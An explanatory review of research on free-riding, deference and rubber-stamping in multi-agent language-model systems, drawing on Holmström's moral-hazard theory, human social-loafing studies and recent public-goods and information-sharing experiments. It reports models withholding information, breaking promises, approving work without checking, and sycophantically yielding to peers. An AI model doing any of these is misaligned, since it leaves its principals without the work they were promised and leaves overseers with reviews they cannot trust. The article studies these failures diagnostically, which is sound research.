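# Free-riding, deference and rubber-stamping in multi-agent language-model systems: what has been observed and why it happens

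## What counts as free-riding, and what else could look like it?

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly reads its situation, chooses a message, tool call or decision, and reads the result. A multi-agent system is a set of such agents that exchange messages or share files while working on a task. Developers build these systems to divide large jobs or to have agents catch each other's mistakes. Since 2023, researchers have reported that agents in a group sometimes do less, or do worse, than one would expect of the same model working alone. Many describe this with terms from the study of people, such as free-riding, social loafing and the bystander effect. These terms also imply a cause. Calling an agent a free-rider, for example, implies that it holds back because it gains more by not contributing, but an agent can hold back for other reasons.

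Most of these systems use one of three arrangements. In multi-agent debate, agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise over several rounds. Developers use debate to improve factual accuracy and reasoning, but according to earlier work reviewed in *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), much of its advantage over a single agent comes from plain majority voting. In a role-based pipeline, agents have fixed jobs, such as planner, coder and reviewer, and pass work from one to the next. In the third arrangement, a lead agent divides the task among workers. Anthropic's research tool has a lead agent that devises a strategy and launches specialised sub-agents to search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026)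 describes the same arrangement on a larger scale, in which one lead and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

Four behaviours come up again and again in reports on such systems. The plainest is low contribution. A student on a four-person project writes two paragraphs and takes the shared grade. This is free-riding only if the student held back because more work would not have paid; a student who could not follow the material might hand in the same two paragraphs. Deference means adopting another agent's answer or judgement because it is that agent's or the majority's, without a reason drawn from the evidence. Someone adds up a restaurant bill correctly, hears three friends agree on a different total, and pays according to theirs. (If a friend had pointed out a forgotten dessert, changing the total would just be learning.)

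Rubber-stamping means approving another's work without a check that could have found it wrong, as when a manager signs an expense claim without opening the receipts. A manager who reads every receipt but misses a forged one has made a mistake, but has not rubber-stamped the claim. Tasks can also be dropped, as when five people leave an office in the evening, each assuming another will lock up, and the door stays unlocked all night. If any of them would have locked it when leaving alone, the failure is diffusion of responsibility.

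### The economic account

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), by the economist Bengt Holmström, gives the standard analysis of free-riding at work. Each member of a team chooses how much effort to make, nobody can observe anyone else's effort, and the team can divide only what it jointly produces. One more unit of effort adds ΔY to the team's output. The member who makes it receives a fraction α of the team's reward, called the private share, and would need a reward of c to make up for the effort. The effort is worth making for the team when ΔY > c, but for the member only when αΔY > c. Moral hazard arises when αΔY < c < ΔY.

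Suppose four agents split a reward equally, and each can run a check that costs it 5 and adds 12 to the reward. Each check leaves the team 7 better off, but the agent that runs it gets back only 3, a quarter of the 12, and so loses 2. If all four run their checks, the reward is 48 and each agent nets 7. If one skips, the reward is 36, the skipper keeps 9 and the other three net 4 each. An agent does better by skipping whatever the others do, but if all four skip, they get nothing. An agent breaks even on a check when its share of the reward is 5/12, or about 0.42, so two agents with equal shares would run their checks and three would not.

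Dividing the reward differently would not deter all four agents from skipping in the example. When the reward falls from 48 to 36, nobody can tell who skipped, so a rule that deters everyone has to reduce each agent's share by at least 5, or 20 in total. But the reward has fallen by only 12, and a rule that pays out exactly what the team produced cannot reduce the shares by more than that. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmström's paper, works through the general proof. For any team of two or more whose members can reduce their effort by small amounts, no rule that always pays out the whole output makes the best level of effort an equilibrium.

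One remedy is to leave some of the reward unpaid. Suppose each agent gets 10 if the reward reaches 48 and nothing if it falls short. An agent that skips its work then saves 5 but loses 10. The drawback is that a team that produces 36 gets nothing. The other remedy is to observe who did what. Holmstrom's working paper of the same title (1981) adds that ranking members against one another helps only through the information it provides, and that competition has no value in itself.

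Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, points out that verifying a claim, inspecting a plan or flagging a risk uses tokens, time and computing power, while the benefit often goes to another agent. But the operator pays for the tokens. Unless somebody arranges for the agent to lose something by spending them, c in Holmström's condition is zero for the agent, and the theory can't explain why it would free-ride.

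### What psychologists found in people

Human groups show the same pattern, and its causes were hard to separate there too. In an early rope-pulling experiment by Max Ringelmann, people pulling alone averaged 63 kg of force, while groups of eight managed 248 kg, about half of what eight separate pullers would give. The shortfall could mean that people pulled less hard or that they pulled out of time with each other. Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, separated these causes by having students shout. The students wore blindfolds and headphones, so the experimenters could make a student believe that others were shouting too when he was shouting alone. With one imaginary companion, students shouted at 82% of their solo intensity, and with five at 74%. Real groups of six reached only 36% of capacity, and Latane and colleagues attributed about half of the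 total loss to poor coordination. They called the other half social loafing, a decrease in individual effort due to the presence of others. One of their explanations is close to Holmström's, that when nobody can identify individual output, each person in a group of n gets back only 1/n of what they put in. They also suggested that people expect others to slack, or settle for making enough noise.

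The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from an experiment in Darley and Latane (1968), *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, in which students overheard what sounded like another student's seizure on an intercom. Of those who believed that they alone could hear it, 85% reported it before the victim's voice cut off, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. Darley and Latane argued that responsibility and potential blame were spread over the group, and that each listener could assume someone else was already acting. Spreading the blame weakens each listener's incentive to act. Assuming that help is on its way is a belief about the facts, which a person with no selfish motive could also hold. The students who did nothing still showed concern, and many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all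 right.

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) is one of several recent papers that apply these ideas to language models. A similar curve in language models need not have a similar cause, because they don't tire as people do when they shout.

### What an incentive can be for a language model

The most literal kind is a payoff written in the prompt. For example, an experimenter might tell the agent that it loses 5 points for making a check and receives a quarter of the team's score. Such payoffs are popular in experiments because they are easy to vary, but the points are only text. Malenfant found that some of the models he tested correctly worked out which action would earn them more points and then took the other one.

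A reward used in training works differently. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters towards whatever raised the reward, and the finished model need not represent a reward at all when it runs. If two agents train together and receive the same reward, one can gradually come to do very little while the other does most of the work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists this among the recurring failures of such training. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) documents a case in ReMA, a two-agent system in which one agent plans and the other reasons. After joint training, the reasoning agent often produced blank messages and influenced the result less than before. Rewording the prompts only partly fixed this.

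Often there is no identifiable incentive of either kind. In the Fermat experiment, as Martin and colleagues describe it, the prompt listed the statements to prove and the tools available. It told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and it told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. The prompt, as described, did not reward helpers for working or penalize them for idling. Many practical systems are more like this one than like an economics experiment, which is a reason to be cautious about using economics to explain their failures.

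### Four explanations and five tests

An agent may contribute less because of what it stands to gain or lose (the incentive explanation) or because it cannot do the task reliably, even if it fully intends to (the capability explanation). For example, a reviewing agent that cannot recognise a subtle bug will approve the code containing it, however diligent the agent is.

Training chat models to be helpful also makes them agreeable. They sometimes agree with a user's wrong answer even when they can produce the right one, which researchers call sycophancy. The same tendency could extend to agreeing with other agents. It is the obvious candidate explanation for deference and a plausible one for rubber-stamping.

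The last explanation is that the instructions assign the job to nobody. Two agents may both be able and willing to run a safety check, but neither does because the prompt doesn't assign it to either of them. The natural remedy is to put someone in charge. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) cites theoretical work by Naumov and Tao in which giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent diffusion of responsibility. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues found that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents working for different users shared a budget. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they interact as peers with no clear hierarchy.

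All four explanations can produce the same transcript. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing the setup, and the table lists the result to expect under each one.

| Test | Incentive | Capability | Trained agreeableness | Job left to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the payoff | Behaviour switches near the point where the private share of the product equals the cost | No switch | Little or no switch | No switch, unless the new payoff also shows whose job it is |
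| Remove the payoff | Holding back stops, unless training instilled it | Failure stays | Failure stays | Failure stays |
| Run the agent alone | Effort returns, because the agent keeps the whole product | Failure stays | The agent keeps its own answer, having no peer to agree with | The agent does the task, having nobody to leave it to |
| Automate part of the task | The agent still holds back on any part that costs it something | Performance recovers once software does the hard part | Performance recovers if software keeps peers' opinions out of view | Performance recovers once software assigns each task to a named agent |
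| Compare reasoning or internal state with the stated answer | The reasoning weighs cost against share | No better answer appears in either | The agent's earlier answer survives behind the stated one, or peers have displaced it | The reasoning overlooks the task or expects another agent to do it |

Changing the payoff is the most precise test of the incentive explanation, because the theory predicts the share at which an agent should start running checks. In the example above, an agent that follows its own payoff should start at a share of about 0.42. If it starts at 0.9, something else probably explains its behavior. A positive result would show that a model acts on payoffs when its prompt contains them, but not that it skips checks for the same reason in a system whose prompt mentions no payoff. An agreeable model might also treat the payoff as a hint about what the experimenter wants.

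Removing the payoff for free-riding solves part of this problem. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an environment in which agents can send each other information at no cost and with no gain to the sender, and are told to maximise the whole group's revenue. An agent that withholds information there is not free-riding in Holmström's sense, because it saves nothing by doing so. Joint training under a shared reward could still have left the agent with a habit of idleness, which no change to the prompt removes.

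A single-agent control, which runs the agent alone, takes little effort, and every study of group behaviour should include it. It can separate capability from incentive, agreeableness and unassigned work, but it can't separate those three from each other because they all predict that the failure will disappear when the agent works alone. Even for capability it can mislead, because working in a team adds tasks that the agent doesn't have alone. Martin and colleagues report that early attempts at the Fermat proof failed when agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform that tracked the open pieces for them solved the problem. Those agents could presumably prove lemmas well enough alone but struggled to keep up with each other's work.

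That episode in effect automated part of the task by accident, which Yadav and colleagues do deliberately. In one condition, software sends every request for information and the agents only decide whether to answer, so any shortfall comes from withheld, delayed or altered replies. In the other, software answers every request truthfully, so the result depends on the agents' ability to ask for the right information and submit finished work. The comparison locates the failure in sending information but doesn't establish why the agent did not send it.

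To explain an agent's behaviour, researchers examine its written reasoning or its internal state. Written reasoning is hard to trust because, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, a model may produce reasons that rationalise a choice instead of determining it. Ni and Zou decode a model's internal activations at the moment it gives way to a majority, looking for traces of the premise behind its original answer. They call what they find a represented premise, not a belief. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) distinguishes agents that keep quiet about a disagreement from agents that adopt the majority's answer. Comparing an agent's internal state with its stated answer can expose the quiet dissenter, but the two match in an agent that has adopted the majority's answer, even if its only reason was that the others gave it.

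## Do agents contribute their share in public-goods games?

In a public-goods game, each player privately decides how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a shared pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. The game suits the payoff test because an agent only has to name a number, so inability to do the work can't explain a low contribution. The agent can still be wrong about which number earns it the most.

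Suppose n players each start with e tokens, and player i contributes c_i of them. The player's payoff for the round is

π_i = (e − c_i) + (m/n) × (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n)

where the multiplier m is greater than 1 but smaller than n. A contributed token costs its giver 1, brings the group m, and returns m/n to the giver. This is Holmström's moral hazard with a cost of 1, a product of m and a private share of 1/n.

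Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each per round. Contributions to a shared pool were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among all seven, so each contributed token returned 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to its giver. If all seven give everything, the pool of 140 grows to 224 and each gets 32. If one keeps its tokens, the other six put in 120, which grows to 192, and each of the seven gets 27.4. The one that kept its 20 tokens then has 47.4. If nobody gives anything, each is left with 20.

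The experiment lasted 15 rounds and added a choice between two institutions, which economists had earlier offered to human players. Every agent joined one at the start of each round, and each institution multiplied and divided only its own members' contributions. In one institution, members saw what the others had given and could then spend extra tokens to reward or punish them. Each token spent on a reward added 1 to the recipient's payoff, and each token spent on a punishment subtracted 3. The other institution allowed neither rewards nor punishments. Agents couldn't talk to each other, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't build reputations or retaliate against a particular agent in later rounds.

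Both features can make contributing the selfish choice. Withholding all 20 tokens in a group of seven gains an agent 15.4, but it loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token on punishing it. The figure of 0.23 also assumes that all seven agents are in the same institution. Each token contributed returns 0.80 to an agent in an institution of two and 1.60 to an agent alone, so an agent alone does best by contributing everything. The contribution prompt included the agent's institution but not how many others had joined it that round.

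The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the results describe earlier models. The table gives averages over five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, which had one run each.

| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Contributions of 15 or more | Sanctioning institution chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
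| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 83% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 77% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 53% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 30% | 66% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 0% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 44% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 24% | 28% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a contribution of 5 or less as free-riding. By that measure, o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B never did. Llama-3.3-70B contributed slightly more than the people in the earlier experiment, who averaged 18.3. Those people used sanctions mostly to punish, whereas every model preferred to use them to reward.

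### Does reasoning cause free-riding?

The bottom five rows of the table are all for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning often leads models to individually rational but collectively harmful strategies. But Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini come from different developers and differ in many ways besides reasoning. It is fairer to compare o3-mini with itself at different levels of reasoning, which users can set.

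The model's mean contribution rose with the reasoning setting, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6, whereas the claim predicts a fall. The share of free-riding dropped from 7% to 0% and then rose to 30%. Most contributions were middling at the low setting, and most were either large or very small at the high setting. Extra reasoning may therefore have moved the model away from a safe-looking compromise, but not consistently toward larger or smaller contributions. This evidence is weak because the high-setting results come from one run of seven agents reacting to the same history.

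In another study, asking a model to reason sharply reduced its cooperation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in several games. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same conflict between private and joint gain. When the prompt told Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before choosing, its cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points. Whether reasoning raises or lowers cooperation seems to depend on the model and the game.

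The agents' written reasons suggest that some of the generosity in the table may be a miscalculation that a stronger reasoner would not make. In one round, o1-mini explained that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is correct where nobody can punish it. Llama-3.3-70B explained a contribution of 20 as a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Ignoring any rewards the contribution might attract, that is wrong, because each token returned only about 0.23 to the contributor. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the explanations. Among those that the increasingly cooperative models gave for their contributions, it found payoff maximisation in 84.5% and arguments for cooperation in 91.5%. Written reasons can be rationalisations, though, so miscalculation is only a possibility.

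Changing the multiplier tests the incentive explanation more directly. With seven members, multipliers of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.5 return about 0.17, 0.23 and 0.36 of each token to the giver. Because all three returns are below 1, an agent that cares only about its own tokens and fears no punishment should always give nothing, while one that also cares about the group should give more as the multiplier rises. Llama-3.3-70B gave between 18.7 and 18.8 tokens at every multiplier. The averages for o1-mini were 4.0, 5.4 and 1.4, so it gave least when a contribution returned the most to it and to the others. The 1.2 and 2.5 conditions had one run each, and the o1-mini figures may be noise, but neither model appears to have weighed the return on a contribution.

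### Do agents play as people do?

People typically contribute about half of their tokens in the first round and less as the game goes on. A common explanation is conditional cooperation, in which people give more when others give more, but slightly less than the others do, so the average falls. Bin Tareaf used a standard version of the game with four players, 20 tokens, ten rounds and a return of 0.4 per token. He compared each model's average contribution with human benchmarks of 50% of the tokens in the first round and 15% in the last, and counted a match when the average was reliably within 10 percentage points of the benchmark.

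Eight of the eleven models with complete results matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven models gave more at the end than at the start, with Gemma-2-9B rising from 50% to 99%. Three gave exactly the same, and one, Qwen3-32B, started at only 15% and fell to zero. A simple simulated conditional cooperator in the same environment fell from 48% to 7%, much as people do.

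Even a first-round match with the human average is weaker evidence of human-like behavior than it seems. Qwen3-14B contributed an average of exactly half its endowment in every run and never changed. Human players also average about half, but individual contributions vary, with some people giving everything and others nothing.

The option to punish raises contributions among people, but it did not help here. Last-round contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, and they fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Contributions didn't change in the two models that never bought any. Presenting the same description of the agent's character as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions by 21 percentage points.

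Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, offers a possible explanation for the missing decline. In level-k theory, a level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. Teo proposes that a language model learns a fixed level for each category of game during training and keeps it regardless of what happens in the rounds.

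To test this, he ran the same four-player game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and varied the randomness of the model's output, its numerical precision, its training and the framing of the prompt. The models' average contributions rose at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, whereas human contributions in the dataset he used fell by 0.91. Model contributions declined under only a few combinations of settings, all of which involved the 3-billion-parameter model with a competitive framing.

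In a separate test, Teo told the agent what the others were contributing on average and asked what it would give. For each extra token in that average, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, depending on the randomness setting. People who cooperate conditionally give 0.5 to 0.7 more. So the model can respond to others roughly as people do when asked directly, but its contributions don't change over ten rounds the way people's do.

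The model also contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, which makes sense because cooperation can then bring more benefit in later rounds. But telling it that a round was the last made no difference except at one randomness setting, even though there were no later rounds to benefit from. Teo takes this as a sign that the model recognises the type of game without working through the rounds. The agents may instead simply be repeating their own past contributions, which they see in the prompt. As Teo acknowledges, the evidence is about behaviour and can't establish what happens inside the model.

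Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, affected the opening contribution more than any other factor. Tuned models made larger opening contributions than untuned models of the same size. This supports the idea that assistant training makes models generous by default. Such a default could hide any effect of the payoffs.

Both studies used fairly small models. Teo notes that in a benchmark by Affonso (2026) with 25 models and 38 games, models did stop cooperating in the last round of a finite game. The failure to look ahead may therefore be a limitation of smaller models.

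### Contributing when it helps nobody

In an ordinary public-goods game, a high contribution can plausibly be explained by the agent's concern for the others. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which this explanation sometimes fails. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they did not contribute. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p. The pool is never paid out.

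If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 and is certain to keep the other 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). The two payoffs are equal at p = 0.5, so a group that wants to maximize its average payoff should contribute nothing when the risk is below 0.5 and exactly 120 when it is above. When p is zero, there is no catastrophe to prevent, so a contribution lowers the giver's payoff and benefits nobody.

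The five models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Huynh and colleagues chose models that a developer might plausibly use to run many agents, so several are their makers' cheaper models rather than their strongest. When six copies of a model played together, all except Grok 4.20 contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk, and Grok 4.20 generally gave far more than it needed to. Human groups in the original version of the game reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero, and only GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. Fear of losing everything could explain contributions at low risk, but not at zero risk.

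The models didn't always misunderstand the stakes. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked them whether contributing 2 every round and reaching the target would pay more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did. Malenfant saw the same gap between calculation and action in his experiments with stated points.

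Some of the waste looks more like a capability failure. Huynh and colleagues also had a model play with five scripted partners. The partners either always gave 0, which put the target out of reach, or always gave 4, which filled the pool without the model. Once the outcome was settled, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped contributing. After that point, Qwen3-235B still wasted 8 to 12 units per game, and Grok 4.20 wasted 11 to 16. The prompt did not show the running total, so these two models may have failed to add up the pool.

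Huynh and colleagues also found behaviour that looks like free-riding but doesn't fit the incentive explanation well. Groups of Qwen3-235B gave 2 units round after round until the last, when almost all of them gave nothing and missed a target they would have reached by giving 2 again. The model skipped the last contribution just as often when the group needed it as when the others' fair shares were already enough. Its skipping followed the round number, not the chance to benefit from the others' contributions.

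GPT-5.6 Luna's behavior in mixed groups is a better candidate for free-riding. When grouped with five copies of Grok 4.20, which overcontributes, it gave 10.5 units instead of its usual 20, and it gave less from the start. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave less in such groups, but they did so by stopping once the pool reached the target, which is not selfish.

### What does the prompt ask for?

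The original prompt in the collective-risk game did not tell the player what to aim for, but it called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. Any of this could have encouraged contributions, so Huynh and colleagues changed the wording in steps. Deleting the hints did not reduce any model's contribution. They then replaced the moral language with neutral terms. A further version also added an opening that described a paid experiment in which only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average total contribution per player, out of 40.

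| Prompt and risk | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no risk | 20.9 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 | 0.0 |
| Neutral, no risk | 18.0 | 19.9 | 18.1 | 39.8 | 0.4 |
| Neutral with selfish goal, no risk | 0.3 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 36.7 | 0.2 |
| Neutral with selfish goal, 10% risk | 19.8 | 20.2 | 6.4 | 36.7 | 7.7 |
| Neutral with selfish goal, 90% risk | 20.2 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 38.7 | 20.1 |

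Neutral wording changed little, but the selfish goal nearly eliminated the pointless contributions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Evidently, these models could calculate that contributing was pointless but did not aim to maximise their own payoff until the prompt included that goal. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at 10% risk to the fair share at 90%, roughly as the incentive explanation predicts. Grok 4.20 hardly reacted to anything. Huynh and colleagues tried only one phrasing of the goal and did not test a goal of maximising the group's payoff, so it is possible that any clear objective, even an unselfish one, would have made the models calculate more carefully.

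This matters when reading other studies, because some tell the agent to be selfish. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included a one-round public-goods game in which each player has 5 tokens and the multiplier is 1.5. The rules in the prompt end with "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." The experimenters assigned each agent a public promise to give between 0 and 5 tokens, told it what the others had promised, and asked what it would actually give.

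In groups of three to five, each token given returned between 0.30 and 0.50 to its giver, so the best way to follow the instruction was always to give nothing, which meant breaking every promise except a promise of zero. Each of the six possible promises came up equally often, so an agent that always followed the instruction would break five in six, or 83%. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke exactly 83%. They did what the prompt told them to do, so this figure is not evidence that they are inclined to free-ride.

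It is unclear why some models in this experiment kept their promises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke only 42% to 49% of its promises, depending on group size, which may mean that it gave some weight to a promise even against instructions. Qwen3-30B broke none, but it was probably repeating the number it had announced rather than honouring a commitment. In a different game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, it kept its promise in about 80% of its decisions although another move would have earned it more without harming the group.

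The prompts of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fall in between. The team deliberately stated no goal, but the prompts showed each agent its accumulated payoff, and the sample history in the paper also gives the agent's rank in each round. The team also told agents to reason deeply about the best strategy when choosing an institution. A model could easily infer from this that it was supposed to win. In a group without sanctions, whoever gives least always ranks highest, so an agent trying to win has even more reason to withhold than one trying only to accumulate tokens.

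To check the effect of wording, the same team described the game as a community project and called the sanctioning institution the "Accountable Group". The payoffs stayed the same, but o1-mini's rate of free-riding fell from 69% to 46%. The team regards its main finding as robust because o1-mini still gave much less than Llama-3.3-70B. That is fair for the ranking of the two models, but the level of free-riding seems less robust. A drop of 23 percentage points is large, though it comes from a single run.

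Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) studied this sensitivity in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They wrote 40 cover stories for each of seven economic games, including a public-goods game, and varied the payoffs within each story. Using some of the stories, they fitted a simple formula that predicts a model's choice from the payoffs alone, then tested it on a story they had left out. For comparison, they also fitted the formula to the left-out story. If only payoffs matter, the two fits should give the same predictions.

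Dong and colleagues measured the gap on a scale from 0, for no difference, to 1. Across four models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two versions of Llama 3.1), it averaged 0.052 for choices between lotteries and 0.464 for public goods. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the public-goods gap by only 0.067. The measure reflects whether predictions differ, not how far apart they are, so 0.464 does not mean that contributions changed by 46%. It does mean that how one of these models contributes under one story is a poor guide to what it will do under another with identical incentives. Dong and colleagues also tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which did well in three other games, but not on public goods.

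### Does a token game predict effort on real work?

There are good reasons to doubt that token contributions predict whether agents do their share of actual work. Giving a token takes no skill and lowers the agent's payoff by a stated amount, whereas checking a proof or searching a database takes skill and usually doesn't affect the agent's payoff. If a new cover story is enough to change contributions, replacing tokens with actual work might change behaviour at least as much.

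In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) measured how 41 open-weight models behaved in a set of economic games, then had teams of agents carry out four kinds of scientific task. A model's behaviour in the games predicted the completeness, quality and accuracy of its team's work. Models that coordinated on high effort in the games produced more accurate reports, and models that withdrew from joint activity did worse on all three measures.

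Models that cooperate more in the games may do better in the scientific work because they are more capable. Size and capability explained only part of the differences in how the models cooperated, but another shared cause, such as a model's ability to keep track of what its partners are doing, could still explain the correlation. A more telling test was to prompt the agents to think about what others know and want. This made them more cooperative in the games. In the scientific work, it led teams to complete more of the task but did not improve the quality or accuracy of their results. A developer might therefore reasonably use such games to choose between models, but should not assume that a prompt that raises contributions in a game will also make the work better.

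Token payoffs could also matter if operators keep or copy the agents that score best. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the payoffs from their own games. Within any group where the risk is below 100%, an agent that contributes less than its partners earns more on average than they do, whether or not the group succeeds. When the whole population was one group of six, copying the higher earners favoured Qwen3-235B, which gave less than its partners. At 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of a model picked at random. In a larger population that mixed at random, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which gave exactly its fair share, when risk was moderate or high. An operator who ranks agents only against their own teammates could therefore end up with free-riders even if none of the agents responds to incentives.

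## Do agents help one another when helping is free?

Yadav and colleagues removed the incentive that selfish agents have to hold back in a public-goods game. In their environment, agents can send information without penalty and keep their own copy.

Ten agents, all copies of one model, work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task needs four specific pieces. For example, one task combines market data for two regions with a quarter's sales and an analysis of one customer segment. An agent that holds only one of these pieces has to ask colleagues for the other three. A public directory shows who holds each piece, so agents know whom to ask. In many group decisions, by contrast, a crucial fact goes unshared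 because only one member knows it.

Once an agent has all four pieces, it can submit the task, earn $10,000 and receive a new task. It can make unlimited requests, transfers and submissions in a turn. It can also falsify a piece before sending it, which halves the recipient's earnings from the task and costs the sender nothing.

If agent i submits s_i tasks, its own revenue is R_i = $10,000 × s_i, and the group's revenue is W = R_1 + R_2 + … + R_10. The prompt tells every agent to maximise W and cooperate with the others, but sending a piece, which can raise W, leaves the sender's R_i unchanged. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch the instruction-utility gap. An agent that follows the instruction sends whatever other agents request, while one that ignores it and maximises only R_i has no reason either to send or to refuse.

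The best policy is simply to ask for every missing piece, send every piece that others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Colleagues answer an agent's request during their own turns, and the agent can submit on its next turn, so a task takes two rounds. Ten agents with two tasks each therefore finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in all. A program that followed this policy averaged slightly more, 204, because pieces spread as the game goes on and agents need to request fewer.

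Yadav and colleagues published the experiment in April 2026. They tested eight models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, and each model played five times. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, finishing 161 of a possible 204 tasks (79%). OpenAI's o3 finished only 34 (17%), while the weaker o3-mini finished 103 (50%).

The team concludes from such reversals that capability does not predict cooperation. The correlation between a model's result and its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, was 0.16. But with only eight models, that figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested eleven models on a different measure, the share of its solo success a model loses when it has to work with copies of itself. The weakest models lost about half, and the loss shrank steadily as capability rose.

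### Separating willingness from skill

A group of agents may finish few tasks because they withhold information or because they are bad at asking for it and submitting their work. Yadav and colleagues tested these causes separately. In one condition, software requested every missing piece in every round, and they attribute any shortfall there to unwillingness. In another, software answered every request, and they attribute any shortfall to lack of skill. The table shows the tasks finished in each condition as a percentage of the ceiling, and two measures of what the agents did when they handled everything themselves.

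| Model | Agents do everything | Software requests | Software sends | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 108% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 52% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 45% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 66% | 68% |
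| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 77% | 11% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro answered more than 100% of requests because it also sent pieces nobody had asked for. Gemini-2.5-Flash most clearly lacked skill. It came close to the ceiling when software made the requests, but reached only 26% when it made them itself, even though every request got an answer. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both conditions.

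The results for o3, which reached 95% when software did the sending and 15% when software did the requesting, are the reverse of Gemini-2.5-Flash's. Both o3-mini and GPT-5-mini followed o3's pattern. Yadav and colleagues infer that these models can do the work but withhold information. Their summary for general readers says that many of the models refused to help.

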